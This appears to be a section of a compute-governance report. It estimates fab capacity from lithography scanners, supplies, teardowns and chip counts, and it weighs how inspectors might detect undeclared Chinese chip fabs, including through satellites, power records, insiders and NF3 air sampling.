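**Speed.** ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* rates that scanner, a recent immersion model, at 295 wafers an hour. Older machines are slower. Raaijmakers's *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer* reports that the rate rose from 175 wafers an hour in 2010 to 275 in the model before the NXT:2050i. *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016) describes an increase from 250 to 275 for the NXT:1980Di, a close relative of the machine that Chinese fabs bought in large numbers. These are the maker's ratings, and scanners often run slower on production layers, so 200 wafers an hour is a reasonable guess for a mixed fleet.

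It is only a guess, though. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* reports that its latest immersion machines have exceeded 6,000 wafers a day, an average of 250 an hour including stoppages. At that pace, seven scanners could do the work of the example fab.

Speeds also change after delivery. ASML reports an average productivity gain of 5 percent over 12 months and sells packages that can bring any NXT machine up to its latest technology. Two years of such gains would let ten scanners do the work of eleven. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* says the company's income from servicing and upgrades grew in 2025 partly because some customers used their tools more heavily and more of them upgraded EUV machines. Inspectors who rely on the speed listed on the original sales sheet could therefore mistake the extra output from an upgrade for the output of a hidden machine.

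Counting the masks a chip needs gives a first estimate of how many immersion passes its wafer makes. A mask is the glass plate that carries the pattern for one exposure. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV Is So Difficult* reports that a Samsung manager expected a 7-nanometre chip made without EUV to need 80 to 85 masks, compared with 60 at 14 nanometres. For TSMC, WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* gives a ratio, measured from a graph, of 1.45 masks at 7 nanometres for each one at 16. Applying that ratio to Samsung's 60 masks gives 87, which roughly agrees with the manager's figure. Many of those masks are for coarser layers that a dry scanner can print. If about half need immersion, the wafer makes about 40 immersion passes.

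Mistaking one process for another would distort the result. WikiChip Fuse reads the same graph as showing that a 5-nanometre process without EUV has 1.91 times the 16-nanometre count, a third more than the 7-nanometre count. If immersion passes rose in proportion, the example fab would need between 13 and 14 scanners. Most fabs also make several products at once. *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) describes a simulated fab that researchers commonly use to test schedules. It has 1,314 machines and between 242 and 583 steps per product, so one wafer can need more than twice as many steps as another.

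Fabs publish utilisation figures, but these compare output with stated capacity and do not measure how long scanners run. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand*, put the long-run average for fabs at about 80 percent. SMIC reported 93.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to AnySilicon. Its rival Hua Hong ran at nearly 103 percent, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). A fab can't exceed its physical limits, so stated capacity can't be a hard maximum and is probably an estimate for a typical mix of products. Inspectors should calculate capacity from the tools instead of relying on the stated figure.

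The same formula gave a sensible answer for EUV machines. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) assumed 160 wafers an hour, 20 passes and 84 percent uptime, or about 60,000 wafers a year per machine. Its worldwide total of about 2 million wafers was close to the 2.16 million it had derived from reports of TSMC's and Samsung's output. This is mild support for the formula, since the TSMC figure was a rumour and the split of Samsung's production was assumed. The result also depends on the machine's model. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML gives its newer EUV model a speed of 220 wafers an hour, which would raise the yearly figure to about 81,000.

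A writer on SemiWiki tried to reconcile reported EUV output with the machines' rated speeds, with less encouraging results. One breakdown of the machines' time that fit the end of 2022 was 20 percent in production, 20 percent in research, and 60 percent idle. If the scanners in the example fab spent only 20 percent of their time on production, the fab would need 41 of them.

### What a mismatch can mean

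Checking chip output against the declared tools is useful when output exceeds what those tools could make, because the excess points to undeclared tools. Before accusing anyone, inspectors would have to rule out upgrades and wafers that another fab had partly processed.

Reported output below the limit is ambiguous. If the example fab reported 15,000 wafers a month instead of 30,000, its ten scanners might be idle half the time, or the fab might be hiding half its output. A state could also hide both machines and the wafers they process. If a fab has twelve scanners but declares only ten, and leaves out the wafers exposed on the other two, its declared output will be consistent with its declared tools.

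Inspectors can repeat the calculation for etching, deposition and other process tools. A state that hid only scanners would appear to own more of the other tools than its declared scanners require. This surplus would be weak evidence of hidden scanners, since fabs often buy spare capacity in cheaper tools to keep their scanners from sitting idle. For the same reason, a faster process tool may not increase a fab's output. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites an industry analysis in which AI raised equipment throughput by 3 to 5 percent in selected uses, but cautions that this gain may not speed up the machine that limits the whole fab.

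If a state hides an entire fab and its chips, these figures won't reveal it. Both the fab's wafers and its scanners are missing from the declared totals, so the formula still balances. To find the fab, inspectors have to look at what it consumes.

### Why company totals are too coarse

SMIC is the natural company to test the check on, because it makes China's most advanced chips and publishes its output every quarter. It shipped about 9.7 million wafers in 2025 and reported utilisation of 93.5 percent, according to KrASIA's *SMIC posts revenue growth in Q4 as expansion weighs on margins*. Its monthly capacity grew by about 111,000 wafers over the year, to 1.06 million. These wafer counts are in 8-inch equivalents, in which one 12-inch (300-millimetre) wafer counts as 2.25, according to SMIC's *Interim Report* (2026).

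Shipments averaged 808,000 wafers a month and capacity about 1 million, which implies utilisation of about 80 percent, well below the reported 93.5. The gap has several possible innocent explanations, such as finished wafers not yet shipped, research wafers, or new machines counted as capacity before they were ready. But it amounts to about 58,000 12-inch wafers a month, which is about as large as the part of SMIC's business that matters for an AI agreement. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's entire capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026.

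A national check on advanced chips alone would be no better. With the inputs from the example, 60,000 wafers a month need about 21 immersion scanners. China has roughly 343 ASML immersion scanners, most of which are presumably used to make memory and older kinds of chip. It could leave hundreds of them off its declaration and still list enough to account for every advanced chip. The check has to cover each fab separately and include every wafer its scanners exposed, including those for memory and older chips.

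### Following the supplies

Baker proposes monitoring what fabs buy, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a registry of chipmakers' production volumes. Some supplies are much better evidence than others.

| Supply | Who records it | How closely it tracks output | What blurs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | Wafer makers, customs, the fab's stores | One for each wafer started | Stockpiles, test wafers, reuse after polishing |
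| Photoresist | Resist makers, customs, the fab's coating machines | At least one coat for each exposure | Waste, and changes in the amount per coat |
| Masks | Mask shops and their suppliers | Follows designs and passes, not volume | One set can print many thousands of wafers |
| Specialty gases | Gas companies, customs | Follows hours of etching, deposition and cleaning | Display and solar factories, long-lasting cylinders |
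| Electricity | Power company | Loosely | Constant cooling and air handling, private generators |
| Ultrapure water | The fab's purification plant; the water company for raw water | Loosely | Recycling, rinsing recipes |

Blank wafers are the obvious place to start, since no fab can make a chip without one. Suppose the example fab bought 480,000 in a year and finished 360,000. Its store grew by 25,000, the number of wafers on the production line grew by 15,000, and engineers used up 60,000 in tests. That leaves 20,000 unexplained. In scanner time this is trivial, about half of one machine, but 20,000 wafers could yield some 320,000 large AI dies even if only one die in five worked. (A die is a single chip as cut from the wafer.)

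Uncertainty about processing time adds another error. *Between Spark and Silicon* reports that the US Semiconductor Industry Association put the time to process a wafer at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips in 2021. SEMI calculates that a fab starting 100,000 wafers a month, with a four-month cycle, always has about 400,000 in process. For the 30,000-wafer fab, assuming a 14-week cycle when it was really 20 weeks would make the estimate of wafers in process about 41,000 too low.

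Stocks and half-finished wafers matter less over a long period. An error of 41,000 wafers could hide a secret line that uses 1,000 a month for more than three years, but after five years the line would have used 60,000. Purchases going back many years therefore reveal much more than those from only the year before the declaration.

Finding a secret fab from national wafer sales would still be difficult. A fab that processed 5,000 wafers a month would use the equivalent of about 1 percent of the capacity of SMIC alone, and makers of memory and older chips buy the same 300-millimetre wafers. An unexplained delivery address would be a better clue than total sales.

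Use of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, tracks scanner activity more closely because a fab uses some for every exposure. Inspectors can estimate the total number of passes from it without knowing how many wafers the fab processes or how many passes each wafer gets. At an assumed 2 millilitres a coat, the example fab would use 2,400 litres a month, and two hidden scanners working at the same rate would add 467 litres. Makers also sell resists designed for immersion scanners, which helps inspectors separate passes on those scanners, the ones that matter here, from passes on dry machines. Resist typically keeps for months, so a state can't easily stockpile it years ahead.

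Foreign companies probably hold most of the records of resist sales to China. Domestic producers have less than 1 percent of the market for resists used with 248- and 193-nanometre light, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. AI Futures Project also warns that Chinese EUV machines could still depend on Japanese resist even if every other part were domestic. This advantage, like that of foreign lenses, will shrink if Chinese makers catch up.

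Masks are poor evidence of production volume, but the number in a set gives the number of lithography passes, which inspectors would otherwise have to estimate. A set for a chip that no declared fab makes would point to an undeclared product or an undeclared fab. Mask shops inside the state keep most of these records, and some fabs make their own masks, so inspectors would want to compare the shops' output with their purchases of blank mask plates.

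Gas suppliers can say how much etching, cleaning or laser gas a fab bought, but estimating wafer output from that requires the fab's recipes. Electricity and water use are even harder to convert into wafer counts. A clean room needs filtered, cooled air whether or not its machines are busy, so halving output does not halve electricity use. Electricity use is therefore a crude measure of a known fab's output, but it may help locate an unlisted site, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests monitoring it to confirm that a fab has shut down.

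For AI chips, inspectors can also count the stacks of high-bandwidth memory that sit beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If a state had obtained 8 million stacks and each of its AI chips took eight, it could have finished at most 1 million chips, whatever its fabs reported. That limit would not cover processors stockpiled without memory or chips that use memory from a new domestic supplier.

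### Taking finished chips apart

Chips sold on the open market give inspectors evidence that the fab's operator can't alter. A teardown laboratory buys a device, removes the chip, photographs its circuits and examines thin slices of it under an electron microscope. The spacing of the transistors and wires identifies the manufacturing process.

Huawei's processors are the best-documented case, though the first sign of SMIC's progress came in 2022 from another chip. *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* (Manners, 2022) reports that TechInsights, which specialises in teardowns, found SMIC had already been shipping a 7-nanometre chip for a year. SMIC had not announced the chip, as SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* noted. In late 2023 Huawei released the Kirin 9000s, a phone processor made with SMIC's N+2 process, and it used N+2 again for the Kirin 9010 and 9020.

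Its next processor, the Kirin 9030, prompted months of speculation about whether SMIC had reached 5 nanometres. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) settled the question in December 2025 by showing that the chip's measurements matched N+3, a new process that shrinks the 7-nanometre design further but falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. China had put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei's Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 Process*, but the company was evidently still able to examine the phone.

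In June 2026, a second laboratory went further and worked out how SMIC had patterned individual layers (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). The finest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres, too close for a single immersion exposure, and their shape is consistent with a method that splits each printed line into four. The next two wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres, need each line split only in two. Splitting lines mostly takes extra deposition and etching, but cutting them to length takes more exposures, so the number of passes can't be worked out from spacing alone. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* offers subscribers a reconstruction of the complete mask set. Inspectors could use such a reconstruction to check a fab's claimed number of passes.

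A teardown can also help date production. In one version of the phone, Ahmad and Wagner found memory with a code showing that a Chinese company had packaged it in the 45th week of 2025. Similar codes on processors could help inspectors tell new output from old stock, if nobody had falsified them.

But TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* acknowledges that nothing in a finished chip shows specifically which tools made it. Ahmad and Wagner decline to say from their images whether any layer of a comparable TSMC chip was printed with EUV. A teardown also cannot show how many tools a fab has, since ten scanners of the same model would produce chips identical to those from twelve.

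A chip's process also identifies the fab that made it less clearly than it did in 2023. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong's group on government orders, and SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is building its own fabs while working with SMIC on process technology. A chip made with N+2 could soon come from any of these three companies. Laboratories also depend on what they can buy. They can get a phone from a shop within days of its release, but an AI chip that goes straight from the packaging plant to a government data centre may never reach them.

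### Counting chips on the market

Analysts can use sales, customers' announcements and data centres to estimate how many chips of a given kind are in use, then compare the total with the declared output. More chips in use than declared would suggest hidden production, even if every declared fab passed its own check.

To convert a chip count into a wafer count, inspectors need the yield, the share of dies that work. Yield can be uncertain, as it is for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. According to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, CSIS put SMIC's yield of fully functional 7-nanometre chips at about 20 percent, and its industry sources said that about 75 percent of Ascend 910C chips survived packaging.

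Suppose that an AI chip combines two dies of 660 square millimetres each. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 such dies. At a yield of 20 percent, 16 dies work, enough for eight chips, and six of those survive packaging. Making a million finished chips a year would then require about 13,900 wafers a month and, given the earlier inputs, the full output of five scanners. At a yield of 40 percent, half as many wafers and scanners would be enough. An inspector who did not know which yield was correct would therefore be unsure whether this one product required two or three more scanners.

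Yields on phone chips are a poor guide to yields on AI chips. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random, and

share of working dies = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A 20 percent yield on the 660-square-millimetre die implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. On the same line, about 71 percent of dies the size of the Kirin 9030, at roughly 140 square millimetres, would work. For this reason among others, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) doubts that N+3 is viable for data-centre chips even though it works for phones.

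Published counts also contain plain mistakes. SemiAnalysis writes that at most 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies, even if every die worked. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives several million a year for the same monthly number of wafers, which is far more plausible.

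Old stock further weakens the comparison, because chips sold in one year may contain dies from several years before. 3DTested reports SemiAnalysis's view that Huawei would have run out of silicon if SMIC had not begun increasing production in the third quarter of 2024, which implies that Huawei had been drawing on an earlier reserve. Counting one company's products would also explain only part of a fab's output, because customers compete for the same wafers. The AI chip designer Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but it shares SMIC's advanced lines with Huawei's AI and phone chips.

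Small errors in a fab's reported use and yield can outweigh the quantity that inspectors are looking for, as could small errors in the badly measured tails at South Africa's enrichment plant, the Y-Plant. A fab that reports a 20 percent yield but achieves 40 can pass off half its good dies as scrap without buying an extra wafer or scanner. But chipmakers follow yield more closely than the Y-Plant's managers followed tails, because chipmakers' profits depend on it. They test dies electrically before packaging them, and their scanners log the wafers they expose. With genuine copies of those records, inspectors could reduce the error well below the two or three scanners in the examples above. To check that the copies are genuine, inspectors could retest a random selection of rejected dies, if the fab has been told in time to keep them.

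## Searching for fabs that were not declared

If a state has left out a whole plant along with its chips, somebody has to find the building.

### What a fab looks like from outside

A fab usually looks like a wide box with few windows. It needs several tall storeys to hold one layer of tools, because fans above the cleanroom blow filtered air down through a perforated floor, and pumps, gas lines and drains fill the level below. The site around it has cooling towers, a plant that purifies water, another that treats acid and fluoride waste, rows of exhaust stacks, and tanks or a small factory for nitrogen. The scanners stand on a thick concrete slab with closely spaced columns, because vibration would blur the patterns they print.

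The figures below are rough estimates, and individual sites can fall well outside them.

| Outside sign | Leading-edge fab, 50,000 wafers a month | Older fab, 30,000 smaller wafers a month | Research line, a few hundred wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom floor | 30,000–60,000 m² | 5,000–15,000 m² | 1,000–5,000 m² |
| Electricity | 100–200 MW, own substation | 10–30 MW, often its own substation | 3–10 MW, ordinary industrial supply |
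| Water a day | 20,000–40,000 m³ | 3,000–10,000 m³ | 200–1,500 m³ |
| Gas and exhaust | Nitrogen factory on site, dozens of stacks | Large tanks, fewer stacks | One or two tanks, a few stacks |
| Staff | 2,000–4,000 | 500–1,500 | 100–300 |
| Construction time | 2–4 years | 1½–3 years | 1–2 years inside an existing building |

A fab's slab and columns are visible to satellites only until the roof goes on. But satellite companies keep their old images, so an analyst who suspects a building today can see what it looked like during construction. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says there are no technological hurdles to monitoring the construction of new fabs. For an initial declaration, old images matter more than monitoring new construction, because most of the fabs a state could omit are already built.

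### Satellite and thermal images

The nearest published test of how well satellites can find computing facilities is on data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier that recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts but fits in about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

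The same clue is less useful for fabs, because they are already large buildings. An analyst would have to look for a combination of stacks, gas tanks and waste treatment, but factories that make displays, solar panels or drugs also have much of this equipment. A large fab is therefore easy to recognise as a high-technology factory but much harder to tell apart from other kinds.

Almost all the electricity a fab uses ends up as heat. Ten megawatts escaping within a single pixel of a public thermal satellite, about 100 metres across, would amount to 1,000 watts per square metre, as strong as full sunlight. But cooling towers carry much of the heat away as water vapour, and a 3-megawatt line among other factories would hardly stand out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* warns that a state could put a data centre underground and pump its heat into a large body of water. The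 same method would work for a fab. Once mixed in, 10 megawatts of heat would warm a river flowing at 10 cubic metres a second by only a quarter of a degree.

Aircraft could photograph a site from an angle and in more detail, but the state being searched can refuse them its airspace.

### Power records, permits and deliveries

An electricity company can easily see a customer that draws 10 megawatts day and night, but many customers fit that description. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, and note that cryptocurrency miners, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and fabs have similarly steady loads.

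Inspectors could use electricity customer records to list sites that need explaining. Suppose a state has 3,000 customers above 10 megawatts, and business registers and satellite images account for 95 percent of them. That would leave 150, a manageable number to investigate. With a threshold of 1 megawatt, the list would be far longer. The state also controls the records and could falsify them to shorten the list. Or it could put a fab inside a power station, where the load might never pass through a customer's meter. Water records have the same weaknesses, and a fab that recycles most of its water needs a smaller supply.

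In most countries a new factory also needs building permits and an environmental review, which may list its chemicals, exhaust stacks and waste. Chinese local governments usually publish these reviews. A government could exempt a secret site, but inspectors could then do a floor-to-list check of the whole country, comparing satellite images with the permit register and asking about any large industrial building that has no file. Construction tenders can also point to a fab, particularly when they specify a vibration-proof floor or a fluoride treatment plant.

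Job advertisements might show that a company wants lithography engineers in a town with no declared fab, but employers can hide who they are. TrendForce's *China's Tech Bypass Chip Sanctions* (2025) relays reports that Chinese chip companies secretly set up entities in Taiwan and disguised their origins to hire engineers. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau named SMIC as one of them. A state could also avoid advertising by transferring staff from a declared fab.

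Suppliers' delivery addresses are harder to hide, because a chip line needs regular deliveries of wafers, gases and resist. They are especially useful if the line is inside a display factory. Displays don't need resist made for immersion scanners, so a delivery of it there would suggest chipmaking. But the state could have everything delivered to a declared fab and forward it by unmarked truck, and the suppliers' records would then contain only the declared address.

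AI chips have proved much easier to trace to an owner than to a building. Epoch AI traced 78 percent of the world's AI chips to their owners, but its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible sites, accounts for 15 percent. Inspectors with sellers' records could likewise know which company bought a scanner but not where it is.

### Insiders

Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, any one of which might be enough by itself if fully implemented. They consider satellite images and open sources to be less robust supplements. In their view, the success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal they are.

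A secret fab needs more people than most secrets do, which helps inspectors because any of those people could reveal it. If each employee independently has a 0.1 percent chance of talking in a given year, a fab with 1,000 staff has a 63 percent chance of being exposed within a year and a more than 99 percent chance within five. For a line with 100 staff, the chances are about 10 and 39 percent. The true chances could be far lower in a state that punishes informers severely, and the assumption of independence fails if employees live together on a guarded site.

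*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests paying informants for verified information, as the US securities regulator does by giving them 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. A state might block employees from contacting inspectors, and the paper suggests regular in-person interviews as a partial solution. Construction workers, truck drivers and neighbours could also provide information, since they might notice a new plant without knowing it was secret.

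### Tracing gases from the air

Chipmakers etch wafers with gases such as carbon tetrafluoride (CF4) and hexafluoroethane (C2F6). They use nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) to clean deposition machines, whose walls collect the same film as the wafers. Some of each gas escapes through the stacks. Finer processes release more of these gases because they involve more etching, lithography and cleaning, according to *ForgetMeNot* (2025), which models fluorinated pollution from computer hardware.

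The gases strongly warm the climate, so atmospheric scientists have tried to trace them to their sources. Arnold, Manning and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia*, used a single station on Jeju Island, off the south coast of South Korea, that sampled the air every 130 minutes. The team estimated the background level, starting from readings on the Irish coast, and treated anything above it as regional pollution. They then used a computer model to follow the air back in time for up to 30 days and find where it had passed within 40 metres of the ground. From this, they calculated which map of emissions best reproduced a year of measurements.

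The map was coarse, with no area smaller than about 3,300 square kilometres (four grid squares of roughly 32 by 26 kilometres each), which is larger than Luxembourg. In South Korea the method repeatedly placed CF4 emissions in two areas in the north-west. Arnold and colleagues presume that these emissions came from the chip industry, but say that the match with real sites needs further study. An NF3 hotspot on the south-east coast coincided with a factory that makes the gas, and an inspector could have mistaken that factory for a fab.

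The method worked much less well for China, which is farther from the station. Arnold and colleagues estimated Chinese NF3 emissions in 2015 at 360 tonnes, plus or minus 1,360. They also dismissed an apparent doubling in their own estimates of Chinese CF4 emissions in 2012, because global measurements showed no matching increase.

An, Prinn and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China*, had nine stations inside the country. They divided China into seven regions and also mapped emissions by province. The main difficulty was that aluminium smelters emit the same two gases. Smelters generally release less than 0.1 tonnes of C2F6 for each tonne of CF4, while chip and display factories release more than 0.4. In eastern China the average ratio was 0.28. If the two industries' ratios were exactly 0.1 and 0.4, factories making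 chips and displays would have produced 60 percent of the region's CF4:

0.4f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.28, so f = 0.6

With ratios of 0.05 and 0.6, which are also possible, their share would be about 42 percent. The method can thus show that a region has a substantial electronics industry, but this is already known for eastern China. It would be more informative in a region that had declared no fabs, although in north-western China emissions from smelters could easily mask those from one hidden plant.

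NF3 emissions are unlikely to be mistaken for a smelter's, but they could come from solar or display factories, which also use the gas. *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions* used data from eight stations to estimate that global emissions rose from 1,930 tonnes in 2015 to 3,380 in 2021. Its estimate for China in 2021 had a margin of error of about 200 tonnes. Weng, An and colleagues later estimated how emissions were distributed within the country in *Nitrogen Trifluoride Emissions in China from 2017 to 2021*.

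A rough calculation suggests that one hidden fab would emit far too little NF3 for regional monitoring to detect. South Korea emitted about 600 tonnes of NF3 in 2015. Suppose all of it came from chip fabs processing the equivalent of 1.5 million 300-millimetre wafers a month. A fab processing 5,000 a month would then emit 2 tonnes a year, a hundredth of the error in the Chinese total. The real figure is probably lower, because display factories and the gas plant also contributed to South Korea's emissions.

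Sampling near the site is more promising. For a source near the ground, a standard estimate of the concentration directly downwind is

concentration = Q / (π × u × σy × σz)

where Q is the emission rate, u the wind speed, and σy and σz describe how far the plume has spread sideways and upwards. Two tonnes a year is 0.063 grams a second. In a wind of 5 metres a second and ordinary weather, the formula gives about 480 parts per trillion of NF3 at one kilometre and 16 at ten kilometres. The normal background is only a few parts per trillion, so both would be easy to notice.

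The state could install burners and scrubbers to destroy the NF3 before it reaches the stacks. If they removed 99 percent, the signal would fall to about 5 parts per trillion at one kilometre and become practically undetectable at ten. Few laboratories can measure NF3 in outdoor air. Arnold and colleagues counted only 20 instruments of their type in operation worldwide, and no other type had been shown to work. Inspectors could fill flasks beside a suspicious building and send them to one of these laboratories, but they couldn't search a large country this way.

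### Fabs that outsiders have found

The plants linked to Huawei in Shenzhen are the best recent test of searching from outside, although nobody was hiding the buildings themselves, which were visible from the street. Construction in the suburb of Guanlan began in 2022, and by 2023 Huawei was rumoured to be involved in five fabs. In May 2025 the Financial Times identified three plants there from satellite images, site visits and people close to the manufacturers, according to heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. Public identification therefore took about three years from the start of construction.

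The newspaper had compared images from 2022 and April 2025. It noticed that the plants shared a distinctive style, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*. This suggested a common owner, but Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* reports that two of the three plants belonged on paper to other companies, the toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory company SwaySure.

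The images showed that the buildings existed, but not who ran them or what they made. Tsai and Li report in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* that one facility the newspaper had attributed to Huawei was probably SwaySure's. They count 11 or more Huawei-linked fabs across China, relying largely on Korean media and industry insiders. Their figures don't quite add up, since they assign nine production fabs to three companies and cite a satellite analysis that found three at SwaySure, which makes 12. They also list ten research sites so large that many analysts suspect some production there. This uncertainty would matter for a declaration because a state could declare a small production line as a laboratory.

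Reports about what the fabs could make were even less reliable. Tsai and Li write that at least five were reportedly capable of processes finer than 7 nanometres. Seven months later, TechInsights said the SMIC-made chip in Huawei's newest phone showed the most advanced chipmaking yet seen from China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). That doesn't rule out finer processes at the other fabs, but no chip on sale confirmed them.

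Analysts have also found links between fabs by looking at what stands next to a known one. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, describe two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, with an automated overhead track that can move wafers between them. One was under US trade restrictions and worked on advanced chips, while the other could still import tools for older ones. They also describe an unrestricted company that was building a cleanroom across the street from a restricted Huawei-linked chipmaker. Patel and colleagues argue that the neighbouring fabs share tools, but they infer this from the layout, without direct evidence of a transfer. They add that a buyer can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. Inspectors should therefore search closely around declared fabs, including in warehouses.

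Sometimes the owner or a customer provides the clue. MinerVa was the customer for the 7-nanometre chip that TechInsights traced to SMIC. Taipei Times (2022) reported that MinerVa displayed such a chip on its website and stated that mass production had begun in July 2021, but did not name the manufacturer. The Next Web (2026) reported that Ding Xuexiang, who oversees China's science and technology policy, paid a publicised visit to a Huawei chip laboratory that year. Officials might stop publicising a facility once an agreement made it illegal.

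The guarded complex that houses China's EUV prototype is a closer parallel to a site that a state wants to hide, and it became known through people close to the project. That shows the value of insiders, but the known cases are a biased sample because they exclude any sites that were never found.

### How small a site each method could find

The sizes in this table are judgements based on the figures above. Nobody appears to have tested these methods against deliberately hidden fabs.

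| Method | Smallest site it could plausibly find | Concealment it survives | Concealment that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A purpose-built fab of several thousand square metres | Front companies and false names | A line inside an existing factory |
| Thermal images | About 10 MW on an isolated site | A misleading building shape | Heat released into water, or hot neighbours |
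| Power and water records | About 10 MW, or less where there is little industry | An underground site | False records, or a large host factory |
| Permits, tenders and filings | Any new plant that applies | A front company that describes its process truthfully | A secret exemption |
| Job advertisements | Several hundred staff | A disguised building | Transfers from declared fabs |
| Delivery addresses | A few hundred wafers a month | An underground or disguised site | Forwarding through a declared fab |
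| Insiders | About 100 staff | Any physical disguise | A few loyal, isolated staff |
| Regional air sampling | Several large fabs together | An underground site with open vents | Gas destruction, or other emitters |
| Air sampling within a kilometre | A few hundred wafers a month | A line in an unrelated factory | Gas destruction, or a host that uses NF3 |

Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. A disguised roof hides a fab from satellites, but the fab still needs deliveries of photoresist. A front company can change the name on a permit without changing the size of the cooling plant. A fab hidden inside a large factory is harder to find because the factory weakens several methods at once.

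### Whether a covert fab could make AI chips

Koopmanschap and Barten claim that covert fabs cannot yet produce frontier AI chips, citing the size and complexity of a fab, and they expect this to hold for the coming years. They give no figures for the size, which depends on how many chips the state wants.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, the test case here, has roughly 60 percent of an H100's performance when running models, according to The Next Web. We can use this figure, with the earlier ones for dies per wafer, dies per chip and packaging losses, to estimate how many wafers the state would need to process each month.

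| Output in one year | At 20 percent yield | At 5 percent yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100 equivalents | 230 | 930 |
| 100,000 H100 equivalents | 2,300 | 9,300 |

At a yield of only 5 percent, the smaller target would occupy one immersion scanner for about a third of its normal working time, and the larger would need just over three scanners. A state could afford slow, wasteful production that might bankrupt a company.

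A covert production line could not shrink in proportion to its output, because it needs at least one of nearly every type of process tool. Even a small line would probably have more than a hundred machines and occupy several thousand square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a covert fab to be larger and easier to detect than the hidden data centre it would supply. That seems right for floor space, staff and deliveries, but doubtful for electricity, because a data centre with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws 10 megawatts and a research line might draw less.

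Complexity is the stronger part of the argument. The line would have to carry wafers through hundreds of steps, and if it had only one machine of a given type, a breakdown of that machine would stop production. Engineers would need months or years to reach even a poor yield. A state that has never made 7-nanometre chips would be very unlikely to succeed in secret. But China already has working processes and experienced staff, so it could copy an existing process and send people who know it.

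The state would also need packaging equipment and high-bandwidth memory. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 16,700 Ascend chips, which at eight stacks each would need about 133,000 stacks of memory. But the state could take that many from a national stockpile of millions without being noticed.

The claim is therefore strong for a newcomer, for a fab producing at commercial scale, and for chips that need EUV. It is much weaker for a state that already makes AI chips with immersion scanners and wants tens of thousands more chips. Whether that quantity matters depends on the agreement. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would start at the equivalent of only 16 H100s.

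Putting such a line underground would hide it from most overhead searches, but only after construction. A cleanroom of 5,000 square metres, with 15 metres of height for its fans and pumps, would require removing at least 75,000 cubic metres of rock, or 7,500 truckloads of ten cubic metres each. Satellites could detect the spoil heap and the traffic. Once the tunnel was finished, the fab would still need power, deliveries and vents, so an underground site would be expensive and could still be detected. Using an existing mine or military tunnel would remove much of the risk of detection during construction.

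A chip line would probably be easier to hide inside another industry's building. South Africa put its nuclear bomb plant inside a vehicle test centre. A display factory would hide a fab better, because it already has cleanrooms, ultrapure water, trained technicians and deliveries of nitrogen trifluoride (NF3). If the factory used 100 megawatts, a chip line using 5 megawatts would look like ordinary variation. Inspectors would have to rely on insiders, deliveries of photoresist for immersion lithography, or the serial numbers of missing scanners.

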